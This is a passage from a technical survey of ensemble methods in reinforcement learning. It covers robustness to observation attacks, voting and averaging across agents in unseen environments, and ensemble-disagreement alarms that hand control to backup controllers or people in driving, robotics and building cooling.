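| Ant | 5,596 | 3,164 | 5,769 | 4,312 |

The set came out ahead in every column pair, but the margins are not equally good evidence of robustness. On Ant the two methods were nearly equal without an attack, so the large gap under attack reflects robustness. On Walker the set was already 52% better with no attack. On HalfCheetah it lost a larger share of its return to the attack than WocaR-PPO did (38% against 29%), and its lead of 142 points is small compared with the spread of 718 between episodes. Three policies were enough to beat the competitors, though training took about twice as long as theirs.

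Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and H steps in which every set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short of the best response to some attacker. With 20 steps, avoiding this shortfall would take more than a million policies. But the shortfall is only guaranteed to be at least a quarter of a point out of a possible 20, so a small set might still do well.

They also describe the worst-case attack on such an agent, which minimises the return of whichever policy in the set does best against it. Their results table does not show whether the attacks targeted the whole set like this. If every policy relies on the same fragile features, that attack can defeat all of them, and EXP3 will only converge on the least bad policy.

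Learning by trial also takes many episodes. With K policies and episodes of H steps, each earning at most 1 point, EXP3 guarantees that the average shortfall from the best policy in the set is at most 2H√(K log K / T) after T episodes. For five policies and 800 episodes, that is 20% of the maximum return. In the experiments, the agent reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes. That is practical in simulation, where a robot can fall over hundreds of times while it learns which policy to use, but a car under attack on a motorway may crash in the first episode.

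## Averaging and voting among agents in unseen environments

An agent can consult several complete agents at every step and act on their average or their vote. This is useful in an unfamiliar building, for example, where the agent may get only one attempt and so can't try several policies in turn and keep the best. Experiments usually train the agents on a fixed set of levels and then test them, without further learning, on new levels from the same generator, which have the same goals and dangers but a different layout or appearance.

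Whether voting helps depends on how often the members are right. Suppose nine agents choose between a safe action and a fatal one, and their errors are independent. If each errs 10% of the time, the majority errs about 0.09% of the time. If each errs 60% of the time, the majority errs 73% of the time. Voting can therefore increase the error rate in environments that most members misread.

### Lava in the next cell

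Kenton and colleagues tested the safety claim directly. Each of their environments is a 5×5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, entering the lava loses 1, and running out of time after 50 steps earns 0. They counted trips into the lava separately from unsolved grids because they considered a timeout acceptable but entering the lava catastrophic. As in the earlier lava field example, average reward alone could hide this difference.

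Kenton and colleagues trained nine DQN agents from different starting weights. They combined them either by averaging their Q-values or by majority vote. They also built a blocker, which works as follows:

1. During training, store every state and action, with a label for whether a catastrophe followed.
2. Train a separate network to predict that label.
3. In a new grid, check the agent's preferred action. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, try the action with the next-highest value.
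4. If no action passes, end the episode.

A single DQN agent trained on 1,000 grids still entered the lava in unseen grids. Averaging the nine agents, using the blocker, and combining the two each reduced these catastrophes, even with very few training grids. In one example, where the lava was directly to the agent's left, going left had the highest value in one of the nine networks but not in the average of all nine.

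The blocker made the agent safer, but when trained on more than 100 grids, the agent with a blocker solved fewer unseen grids than plain DQN, possibly because the blocker also rejected safe actions. The results held whether the agent saw the whole grid or had to uncover it as it moved.

### A jump decided several steps earlier

The ensembles helped much less in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs to the right and jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They then combined each group of five by majority vote or by averaging the scores from which each policy computes its action probabilities. Neither ensemble was significantly better than a single agent at avoiding lava or reaching the coin, though there was a slight improvement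 with 10 training levels.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how soon the catastrophe follows the fatal action. In the gridworld it follows immediately, but in CoinRun the character spends several steps in the air before landing in the lava, and nothing it does in mid-air can save it. The agents must therefore recognise a bad jump before they make it. The gridworld's blocker would not solve this problem, because it detects only actions that lead immediately to a catastrophe.

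This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The CoinRun ensemble had five members instead of nine, used a different algorithm, and combined policies instead of Q-values. CoinRun also gave a reward of −5 both for falling into the lava and for running out of time, whereas the gridworld penalised only the lava.

Voting at every step can also make an ensemble fail where each member would have succeeded alone. Suppose five agents can all jump over a lava pit, but each jumps from a different spot and votes to keep running everywhere else. At each spot, the vote is four to one against jumping, so the ensemble runs into the lava. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

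### Predicting the fall

The five agents' value functions turned out to be more useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates into a single score,

U = αμ + βσ,

and predicted a catastrophe whenever U crossed a threshold. A good threshold catches most real catastrophes without raising many false alarms, which would waste the time of a person on call to intervene.

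The tests used 1,000 unseen levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the standard deviation clearly improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step. It helped less for agents trained on 25 levels, or when the task was to predict a catastrophe within the next ten steps. The smaller benefit with 25 training levels is consistent with the standard deviation measuring epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as agents see more levels.

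The predictions were best one step before the fall, but a warning then comes too late in CoinRun because the character is already in the air. They would be more useful in a task where braking or stopping can still prevent harm at the last moment.

### Hidden information in a fully visible world

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) gives a theoretical reason why combining good agents may not produce a good agent for a new environment. Its example is a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a map. With enough practice, it reads every map in its training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. But if it misreads 10% of new maps, it would do better to look through the windows.

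The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot hasn't learned to read every map, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation as an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the full state. In the epistemic version, an environment is drawn at random at the start of each episode from those consistent with the training data, and the agent isn't told which. If the probabilities assigned to the environments are right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in the unseen environment.

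The best policy for this problem can differ from the best policy for every candidate environment. In one of their constructions, two environments are equally likely, and the agent chooses among three actions at every step:

| Action | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent without memory should always stay, although staying is not the best action in either environment A or environment B. If one member has learned the best policy for A and another the best policy for B, neither ever votes to stay, so no voting rule can select that action.

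Averaging the members' Q-values would find it, because the averages favour staying. But averaged Q-values don't include the value of what an action reveals, since each member's Q-values are estimated as if its own environment were the real one. An agent with memory could do better by trying switch 1 once. This loses 0.5 points on average but reveals which switch earns 1 point at every later step.

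Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every candidate environment and still do worse on average than choosing actions at random. Suppose an action earns 1 point in 99 of 100 equally likely environments but loses 200 in the last, while doing nothing earns 0. The action averages −1.01 points, and choosing between the two by a coin toss averages about −0.5. If 100 agents have each learned the best policy for a different one of these environments, they vote 99 to 1 for the dangerous action, because a majority vote ignores the size of the possible loss.

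Ghosh and colleagues also showed the effect of hidden information in an experiment where an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. The agent had up to 20 guesses per picture and lost a point for each wrong one. DQN learned to give the same answer every time, which works on training pictures but makes it repeat its mistakes on new ones. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other eliminated wrong answers one by one.

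Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Repeating the most likely label gives an average of 8 wrong guesses, while ruling out each wrong guess gives 0.5. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, choosing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. This gives about 1.7 wrong guesses. Random behaviour can therefore partly make up for missing memory, provided the agent is random only where it is uncertain.

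### Linking the members

LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, uses an ensemble to decide where to act randomly:

1. Draw four random resamples of the training levels, so that each stands for one possible version of the world.
2. Train a PPO policy on each resample, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.
3. Form the combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any member gives it. Then rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

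Suppose three members choose left with probability 0.9 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.9. A majority vote always goes left, and averaging the probabilities goes left 70% of the time. LEEP gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so one dissenting member is enough to make it go right half the time. If all four members favour left at 0.9, LEEP goes left 90% of the time.

The penalty in the second step is meant to prevent the members from learning incompatible strategies. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy's return is at least the members' average return on their own resamples, minus a term that grows with their differences from the combined policy. The guarantee is weak in practice because, with γ = 0.99, the term multiplies a measure of these differences by about 14,000 times the largest reward, while no return can exceed 100 times that reward. The bound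 supports using a penalty but doesn't determine its size, which Ghosh and colleagues chose by experiment on one of their test games.

The experiments used four games from Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on unseen levels fell below that of random play during training, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO on Maze, but by less than LEEP did. Averaging the members' probabilities worked less well than taking the highest.

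The advantage did not extend to most of Procgen. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran LEEP on all 16 games, and it had lower test scores than PPO on 13 of them. On Miner, LEEP scored 1.9 even on its training levels, against 11.3 for PPO, so it had barely learned the game rather than failed to generalise. LEEP splits among its members the experience that a single PPO agent would train on, and both this and the penalty may slow their learning.

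### Exploring when the members disagree

Zisselman and colleagues agree that an uncertain agent should explore but argue that random actions are a poor way to do it. Their algorithm, ExpGen, trains a separate policy for exploration. This policy ignores the game's reward. Its own reward increases with the distance between each new image and similar images from earlier in the episode, so it learns to visit as many different places as possible.

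The ability to explore carried over to new levels much better than the ability to win. After training on 200 levels, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on unseen levels than on training levels in Maze, 8.5% lower in Jumper and 4.3% lower in Miner. For agents that pursued the game's reward, the drops were 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. A plausible reason is that an agent can memorise the route to the goal in each training maze, whereas good exploration doesn't depend on where the goal is.

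ExpGen combines the exploration policy with ten reward-seeking agents:

1. Each of the ten agents proposes an action.
2. If enough of them propose the same action, take it.
3. Otherwise, let the exploration policy act for a random number of steps, then ask the ten again.

Exploration should bring the agent to a place where the ensemble's members agree. Exploring for a random number of steps prevents a loop in which the exploration policy moves the agent one step away and the ensemble immediately moves it back.

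The table shows average scores on unseen levels for seven of the games. IDAAC, the strongest earlier method overall, trains a single agent to ignore irrelevant features of a level:

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
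| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |

ExpGen did best where the agent has to search for something, as in Maze and Heist. In BigFish and Plunder, levels differ mainly in appearance, and learning to ignore colours helped far more than ExpGen did. The two approaches can be combined, and an ExpGen ensemble of IDAAC agents scored 7.8 on Maze and 18.5 on BigFish.

Most of the improvement on Maze came from the exploration policy, not from the ensemble. Ten agents that took random actions when they disagreed scored 6.2, compared with 5.6 for PPO. Replacing the random actions with the exploration policy raised the score to 8.2. The number of agents hardly mattered, since an ensemble of four scored 8.0. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because doubling PPO's training raised its score only to 5.8.

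These gains in reward don't show that ExpGen avoids more catastrophes. An agent that fails in Maze only runs out of time. CoinRun contains hazards, but there Zisselman and colleagues let any single agent's proposal count as agreement, so disagreement never triggered exploration. They chose the required level of agreement separately for each game, from one agent in CoinRun to eight of the ten in Heist. A designer would need a set of held-out levels to choose this level of agreement for a new task.

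Exploring when the ensemble members disagree could be dangerous near lava, where they might disagree precisely because one of them has detected the hazard. The exploration policy has some incentive to avoid lava, because it earns less when an episode ends early. In Maze it even learned to avoid the goal, which also ends the episode. But it might not detect an unfamiliar hazard. Zisselman and colleagues warn that a wrong action can lead to disaster in some domains, and suggest using a second ensemble to rule out unsafe actions. That ensemble would work only for dangers its members can detect.

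### Many copies of one agent

Training ten agents from scratch takes a lot of compute. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one agent and distils it several times, each time training a new network to imitate the original agent's actions on a set of recorded states. The ensemble acts on the average of these networks' outputs.

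Their theory separates the error that more copies can remove from the error they can't. They consider environments that are rotated versions of one another, and a policy that should act in the same way in all of them. If the original agent is optimal in its training environments, then under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, the following holds with high probability:

loss of return in new environments ≤ c × (κ C₁ + C₂/√N).

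Here N is the number of copies, and c, C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on N. The number κ measures how poorly the training environments cover the full range of rotations. Adding copies shrinks only the second term, so the first term limits how much an ensemble can help, much like the shared error that remains after averaging.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. The arm's shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target, but the training environments include only a few evenly spaced positions. The return on the training positions was about 1.17 in every case, and the returns on new positions, averaged over 20 runs, were as follows:

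| Training positions | Copies | Return on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Averaging 100 copies helped, but training a single copy on twice as many positions helped more. A designer who can collect more varied data would probably gain more from doing so than from averaging copies.

When new environments aren't available, the agent can also gather more varied data within the old ones. In Four Rooms, a small maze-like grid, Weltevrede and colleagues used an exploration policy to move the original agent to unusual starting points and recorded what it did from there. An ensemble of ten copies trained on these recordings generalised significantly better than the original agent. The recordings required only about 12% more experience than the agent's own training. Again, the experiments measured return and included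 no catastrophes.

### Batteries, motors and power grids

Many machines need a continuous command, such as a charging rate or a steering angle, so designers usually average the members' actions instead of counting votes. This works if the average of two good actions is also good, but if one agent steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average steers straight into it.

Averaging suits home battery control because a charging rate between two reasonable rates is usually reasonable too. Zhumabekov (2023), in *Ensembling Diverse Policies Improves Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained policies to control home batteries using five months of data from one group of buildings, then tested them on the remaining seven months of data from other buildings. The ensemble averaged the policies' charging rates, giving more weight to policies that were more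 certain. It had lower electricity and emission costs than a single policy in the new buildings but not in the training buildings, so the benefit came from better generalisation rather than generally better control.

Zhumabekov also found that adding a training term that pushed the policies apart further reduced costs in new buildings. The uncertainty-weighted average appeared to do better than a plain average or the action of the most certain policy. But more diversity isn't always better. In *SEERL*, Saphal, Ravindran and colleagues (2021) saved five policies at intervals during a single training run, raising the learning rate sharply after each save so that the next policy would differ. On the game Breakout and a simulated running robot, this ensemble beat an ensemble of five independently trained policies. Saphal and colleagues attribute this to the independent policies differing so much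 that voting rarely produced a good action. They tested the ensembles on the training tasks, so the result concerns how to combine policies, not how well they generalise.

Pochelu, Petiton and Conche (2022), in *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control*, compared ensembles with the best of many individually trained agents. They trained 100 ensembles of four agents and 400 single agents, then selected the best ensemble and the best single agent in a validation run. They did this for an electric motor and a small power grid, each with two learning algorithms. Across the four settings, the ensemble's reward was 0.98, 1.38, 1.54 and 19.1 times that of the best single agent, a median improvement of 46%. The ensembles' results also varied less between training runs in three of the four settings, by a median factor of about 3.6.

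The range from 0.98 to 19.1 is too wide for the median to predict the result in a fifth setting. The tests also differed in how much they changed the environment: the power grid test used new sunlight data, while the motor tests changed only the random seed. Pochelu and colleagues caution that averaging highly specialised agents could steer the system into states that none of them has much experience of.

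The motor simulator used by Pochelu and colleagues has explicit safety limits. If the motor exceeds one, the episode stops and the agent receives the lowest possible reward. A higher total reward could therefore come from fewer violations, or from better control during runs that never came near a limit. Pochelu and colleagues did not report the number of violations, so their results can't distinguish between the two.

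## Disagreement as a signal to stop or ask for help

An ensemble can also leave the choice of action to the policy and serve only as an alarm. At every step, the system does the following:

1. Compute each member's output for the current state and the proposed action.
2. Measure the disagreement, for example as the variance of the outputs.
3. If it is below a threshold, carry out the action.
4. If it is above the threshold, hand control to a policy that returns the robot to its starting point, to a simple controller that engineers trust, or to a person.

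This alarm needs a well-chosen threshold and a response that is safe in whatever state the robot is in when the alarm goes off. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, it does not need a predicted trajectory or a list of limits.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a delivery robot takes 100,000 steps in a week, and 100 of them are dangerous. With a low threshold, its alarm goes off on 95% of the dangerous steps and on only 5% of the safe ones. That sounds like a good detector, but fewer than 2 in 100 of its alarms are real, because safe steps are so much more common. The designer can raise the threshold, at the price of missing more dangers:

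| Threshold | Dangerous steps caught | Safe steps flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

The best threshold depends on how disruptive each alarm is. If the robot only pauses for a second, the 4,995 false alarms take up 83 minutes a week, which may be acceptable for catching 15 more dangers than the middle threshold does. If a person has to look at the camera for a minute each time, the false alarms take up 83 hours a week, and someone who has answered fifty in a row may not look closely at the next one. In practice, alarms tend to come in bursts, so a person would have fewer separate incidents to check than there are alarms in the table.

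### Aborting while the way back is open

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) uses an ensemble to decide when a robot should abandon a task and go back to its starting point. The method trains a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to return the robot. The aim is to avoid hard resets, in which a person has to put the robot back. The reset policy's Q-function scores each of the forward policy's actions before the robot takes it. If the score is below a threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for returning the robot and 0 otherwise, the score is the estimated probability of a successful return.

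A single Q-function may be badly wrong about states the robot has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble and compare three rules for aborting. Suppose five members put the chance of getting back at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Rule | Abort if | With Q_min = 0.4 | With Q_min = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The highest estimate is below Q_min | Continue | Continue |
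| Realist | The mean is below Q_min | Continue | Abort |
| Pessimistic | The lowest estimate is below Q_min | Abort | Abort |

In a small gridworld with states the agent could not leave, only the optimistic rule led to efficient exploration. With the other two rules, the agent failed to solve the task once Q_min was large. Too much caution kept the agent from gathering the data it needed, as with strict safety filters.

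On simulated robots, however, the choice of rule had little effect on the number of hard resets or the final reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helped mainly by making the estimates less biased in new states. If so, the benefit came more from combining several estimates than from treating their disagreement as a warning. On a puck-pushing task, a single network failed to learn and still needed many hard resets. Enlarging the ensemble to as many as 50 members reduced the resets only slightly.

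On the pushing task, the full method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. On a task where a robot runs on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a danger until it has experienced that danger, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. This is tolerable when the danger is a puck out of reach, but not when a robot could fall off a real cliff.

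### Traffic faster than in training

A series of driving studies used ensemble disagreement as a warning after training instead of during it. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an ensemble with randomized prior functions to drive on a simulated motorway. The vehicle took a predefined safe action when the members disagreed too much, which happened in situations far from the training data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied the method to intersections. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the Q-values divided by their mean, so that the threshold would not depend on the scale of the rewards. The method prevented all collisions in traffic like that seen in training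 and most collisions in other traffic.

At a junction, a vehicle faces both chance, such as whether a car emerges from behind a building, and gaps in its own knowledge. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, separate the two. Each of ten members predicts a range of possible returns, in the form of quantiles (the return that outcomes fall below 10% of the time, 20% of the time, and so on). The method then calculates

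- risk: average each quantile over the members, then take the variance across quantiles
- disagreement: average each member's quantiles, then take the variance across members.

With two members and three quantiles, the results might be:

| Situation | Member 1 | Member 2 | Risk | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden side road | −10, 10, 10 | −10, 10, 10 | 89 | 0 |
| Unusually fast car | 8, 8, 8 | −4, −4, −4 | 0 | 36 |

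Hoel and colleagues simulated a 12-metre truck crossing a busy junction with a blocked view. It switched to a backup policy, normally stopping before the junction, if either quantity exceeded its limit. In traffic like that seen in training, the results were as follows (the limits are standard deviations):

| Limit on risk | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
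| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Checking for disagreement removed the last collisions and added less than 2 seconds per crossing, whereas tightening the limit on risk added 24. Disagreement is therefore useful even in familiar traffic, probably because some dangerous situations are rare in training.

To test the truck in unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s, the maximum in training, to 25 m/s. Collisions increased sharply without a limit on disagreement but stayed close to zero with a strict one, although the truck ran out of time more often. When the ensemble was too small, or its fixed random networks had too little influence, its members did not disagree enough to flag the fast cars as unfamiliar.

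This is good evidence that the alarm can respond to a change that appears directly in the agent's inputs, because the networks receive each car's speed as a number and 25 m/s is well outside the range they trained on. It is weaker evidence that the alarm can respond to changes that are harder to see, such as the slippery floor on which an ensemble of world models disagreed less than usual.

Choosing a threshold is also easier in this test than it would be on a road. A designer can adjust the threshold after training, and Hoel and colleagues show the effect of several thresholds on the same increase in speed. But someone choosing a threshold in advance would have only ordinary traffic to go by, and one that is just strict enough to flag cars at 25 m/s may not flag a cyclist on the wrong side of the road.

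### A penalty instead of a threshold

Switching suddenly to a backup controller can make a vehicle unpredictable, and stopping is not always safe. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore avoid a threshold altogether. Their simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. Five networks with memory predict the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible movements. Each network runs 20 times with different units switched off at random, a technique called dropout, which gives 100 predictions per movement. The robot then chooses the movement with the lowest cost:

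200 × variance of the predictions + 25 × their mean + 2 × time to the goal.

Suppose the direct path takes 5 seconds and a detour takes 7, and the mean predicted probability of a collision is 0.1 for both. If the variance is 0.04 on the direct path and 0.01 on the detour, the costs are 20.5 and 18.5, so the robot takes the detour. If both variances were 0, it would take the direct path.

Lütjens and colleagues tampered with the robot's observations in ways absent from training and compared it with an identical robot that ignored the variance:

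| Observations of the pedestrian | Average uncertainty | Collisions, compared with ignoring the variance |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Missing observations produced the second-highest uncertainty but no reduction in collisions. The penalty can help the robot choose a safer movement only if the uncertainty differs between movements, because equally high uncertainty for every movement leaves their ranking unchanged.

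In another test, the pedestrians did not cooperate to avoid collisions, although they had in training. The uncertainty did not rise significantly, even though this was the kind of danger that motivated the work. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the behavior may have been too similar to the training data, since cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead when the robot is far away, or that dropout may have made the estimates overconfident. Kahn and colleagues had already warned that dropout underestimates uncertainty, and that the few separately trained networks a robot can practically use often measure it inaccurately.

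Uncertainty that is always high is also uninformative, because it doesn't show when to stop or ask for help. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was always high, whatever the disturbance, and that dropout was the better basis for choosing safe actions.

### Handing over in a chemistry laboratory

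*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the disagreement alarm to a robot arm that handles glassware. The ensemble members learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, but the alarm works the same way. Each member trains on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, and the arm follows the average of the members' actions. If they disagree too much, a rule-based controller finishes the task.

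Jones and colleagues set the thresholds as follows:

1. Run the ensemble without the alarm and keep the successful runs.
2. For each of the seven components of the action, record how much the members disagreed.
3. Set that component's threshold so that 90%, 95% or 99% of these readings fall below it.
4. Switch only if at least three components exceed their thresholds repeatedly, in 8 of the last 9 or 10 steps.

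The last rule prevents brief spikes from triggering the alarm. Jones and colleagues measured its effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Requiring eight high readings instead of one raised the score from 0.67 to about 0.9. However, a detector that scores 0.9 when failures are common can still raise mostly false alarms when they are rare. For example, a detector that catches 90% of failures and flags 10% of successes scores 0.9 if half of all runs fail, but if only 1% fail, it raises 11 false alarms for every correct one.

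The table shows success rates in simulation, with the strictest of the three thresholds:

| Task | One policy | Ten members, no switching | Ten members with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 75.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Pick up and place | 67.7% | 69.0% | 96.3% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% |

Switching to the rule-based controller clearly helped on the second task. The alarm's contribution is less clear, because the comparison had no run in which that controller did the whole task or took over at random moments. If the controller is simply better at placing objects, switching to it for almost any reason would raise the success rate.

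Jones and colleagues also counted how often the arm dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. A single policy did so in 62.3% of attempts to insert a vial. The ensemble greatly reduced this, but switching to the backup controller did not improve safety further. A vial released at a slight angle toppled out of the rack, and the backup controller could not undo that. Sometimes a vial sat badly in the rack without any unusual disagreement, so the alarm did not trigger. On the lifting task, the backup controller occasionally took over at an awkward moment and caused the object to tip. The physical robot also ran the pick-and-place task without further training, but the success and safety figures all come from simulation.

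### Cooling two buildings

A value ensemble with a fallback has also controlled real equipment. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. An ensemble of ten networks, trained in the standard way, predicts the plant's energy use and 24 measurements that have to stay within limits. Every five minutes, the system chooses new settings:

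1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the fixed limits on the equipment.
2. Discard every combination for which the members' mean prediction plus one standard deviation breaks a limit.
3. Usually, choose the remaining combination with the lowest mean energy use plus one standard deviation. In 5% of cases, explore a promising but uncertain one.
4. If no combination remains, return control to the plant's ordinary rule-based controller.

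If the water must not exceed 45°F and the mean prediction is 44°F, the system keeps the settings when the standard deviation is 0.5°F and discards them when it is 1.5°F. The ordinary controller also took over if the system broke a limit by too much, and operators could switch back to it at any time.

The learned system and the ordinary controller alternated days for three months at each site. The learned system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often as the ordinary controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this as evidence from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues had no time to test the system without the ensemble, so the results don't isolate the ensemble's effect. At least some of the handovers occurred because the engineers had specified contradictory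 limits, not because of uncertainty.

The early networks also had a fault that disagreement is unlikely to reveal. The old controller had used nearly the same settings throughout the historical data, so the networks learned to predict from the state of the plant and often ignored the settings. The world models that ignored a block's motion had the same kind of fault. The engineers found it by checking predictions against known facts, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They corrected it by restricting the inputs and training only on data from the new system, which varied the settings more.

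### Asking an expert during training

An agent that asks for help can also learn from the answer. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. When either the disagreement among its ensemble members or the predicted risk of its chosen action is high compared with recent values, the car asks an expert program what to do. The car then trains on the expert's actions as well as its own experience. A fixed threshold would not work well, because disagreement is large at first and shrinks as the car learns. But a relative threshold controls only how often the car asks and doesn't limit how much danger it accepts, because a car that asks about the most uncertain tenth of its steps does so whether it drives well or badly.

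After each request, the car follows the expert for several steps and then has to manage alone for several more. The table shows how often the trained car succeeded at junctions it had not seen, without the expert's help. The budget is the share of training in which it could get advice:

| Advice during training | Budget | Success in dense traffic | Success in the densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
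| None | – | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| One step at a time | 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Five steps at a time | 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Five steps at a time | 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Five steps at a time | 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

Single steps of advice did not help, perhaps because one step doesn't show the car a complete manoeuvre. Too much advice was worse than none, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to overreliance on the expert. The best gains are encouraging but not large, at 5 to 7 percentage points with standard deviations of about 3 to 7 points. The experiment did not include advice at random moments, so it can't show that uncertainty is a good guide to when to ask. Abouelazm and colleagues also tested an alarm that stops the trained car in response to predicted risk, not disagreement. This raised success in dense traffic to 76%.

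### Alarms that come too late

A correct alarm is useless if no safe action remains, as in CoinRun when value functions predicted a fall while the character was already in the air. The truck in Hoel and colleagues' study can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If the ensemble members first disagree when it is 30 metres from the junction, it will stop among the crossing cars. In the test with fast cars, the truck started at 7 m/s, from which it can stop in about 8 metres, so there was more time for an alarm to be useful than there would be at full speed.

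Hoel and colleagues' backup policy stops the truck only if it can stop before the junction, since braking in the middle of the junction could cause more collisions. Otherwise the truck carries out the action that the agent originally recommended, even though the alarm has just flagged that decision as unreliable. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need a more advanced backup policy and probably a separate safety layer underneath.

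*Leave no Trace* addresses the risk of stopping too late more directly, by checking before each action that its reset policy can still return the robot to its starting state. A predictive safety filter similarly checks that its backup controller can still take over. The check in *Leave no Trace* relies on a learned Q-function, so it can be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the policy.

### Members that agree after the world has changed

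Lin, Guo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* that the Q-functions of Bootstrapped DQN tend to coincide once the agent has mastered an unchanging task, so their disagreement can no longer signal uncertainty if the environment changes. They did not test this, but we would expect it if disagreement measures a lack of data. For example, after a robot has crossed a bridge ten thousand times, every ensemble member assigns the crossing the same high value, and the members still agree if a support cracks out of sight. Randomized prior functions don't help, because training has already cancelled their differences for those inputs.

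Lin, Guo and colleagues monitor the agent's results instead. In tasks that end in success or failure, they train a value function to predict the chance of success. When the environment changes and the agent starts to fail, the prediction falls, and the agent responds by varying its actions more. In simulated tasks such as throwing a ball into a basket, the agent generally recovered faster than agents that adjusted their exploration in other ways. This signal reacts to changes that an ensemble would miss because its members agree, but only after the agent has failed several times. That is too late if the first failure destroys the robot, as a fall from a broken bridge could.

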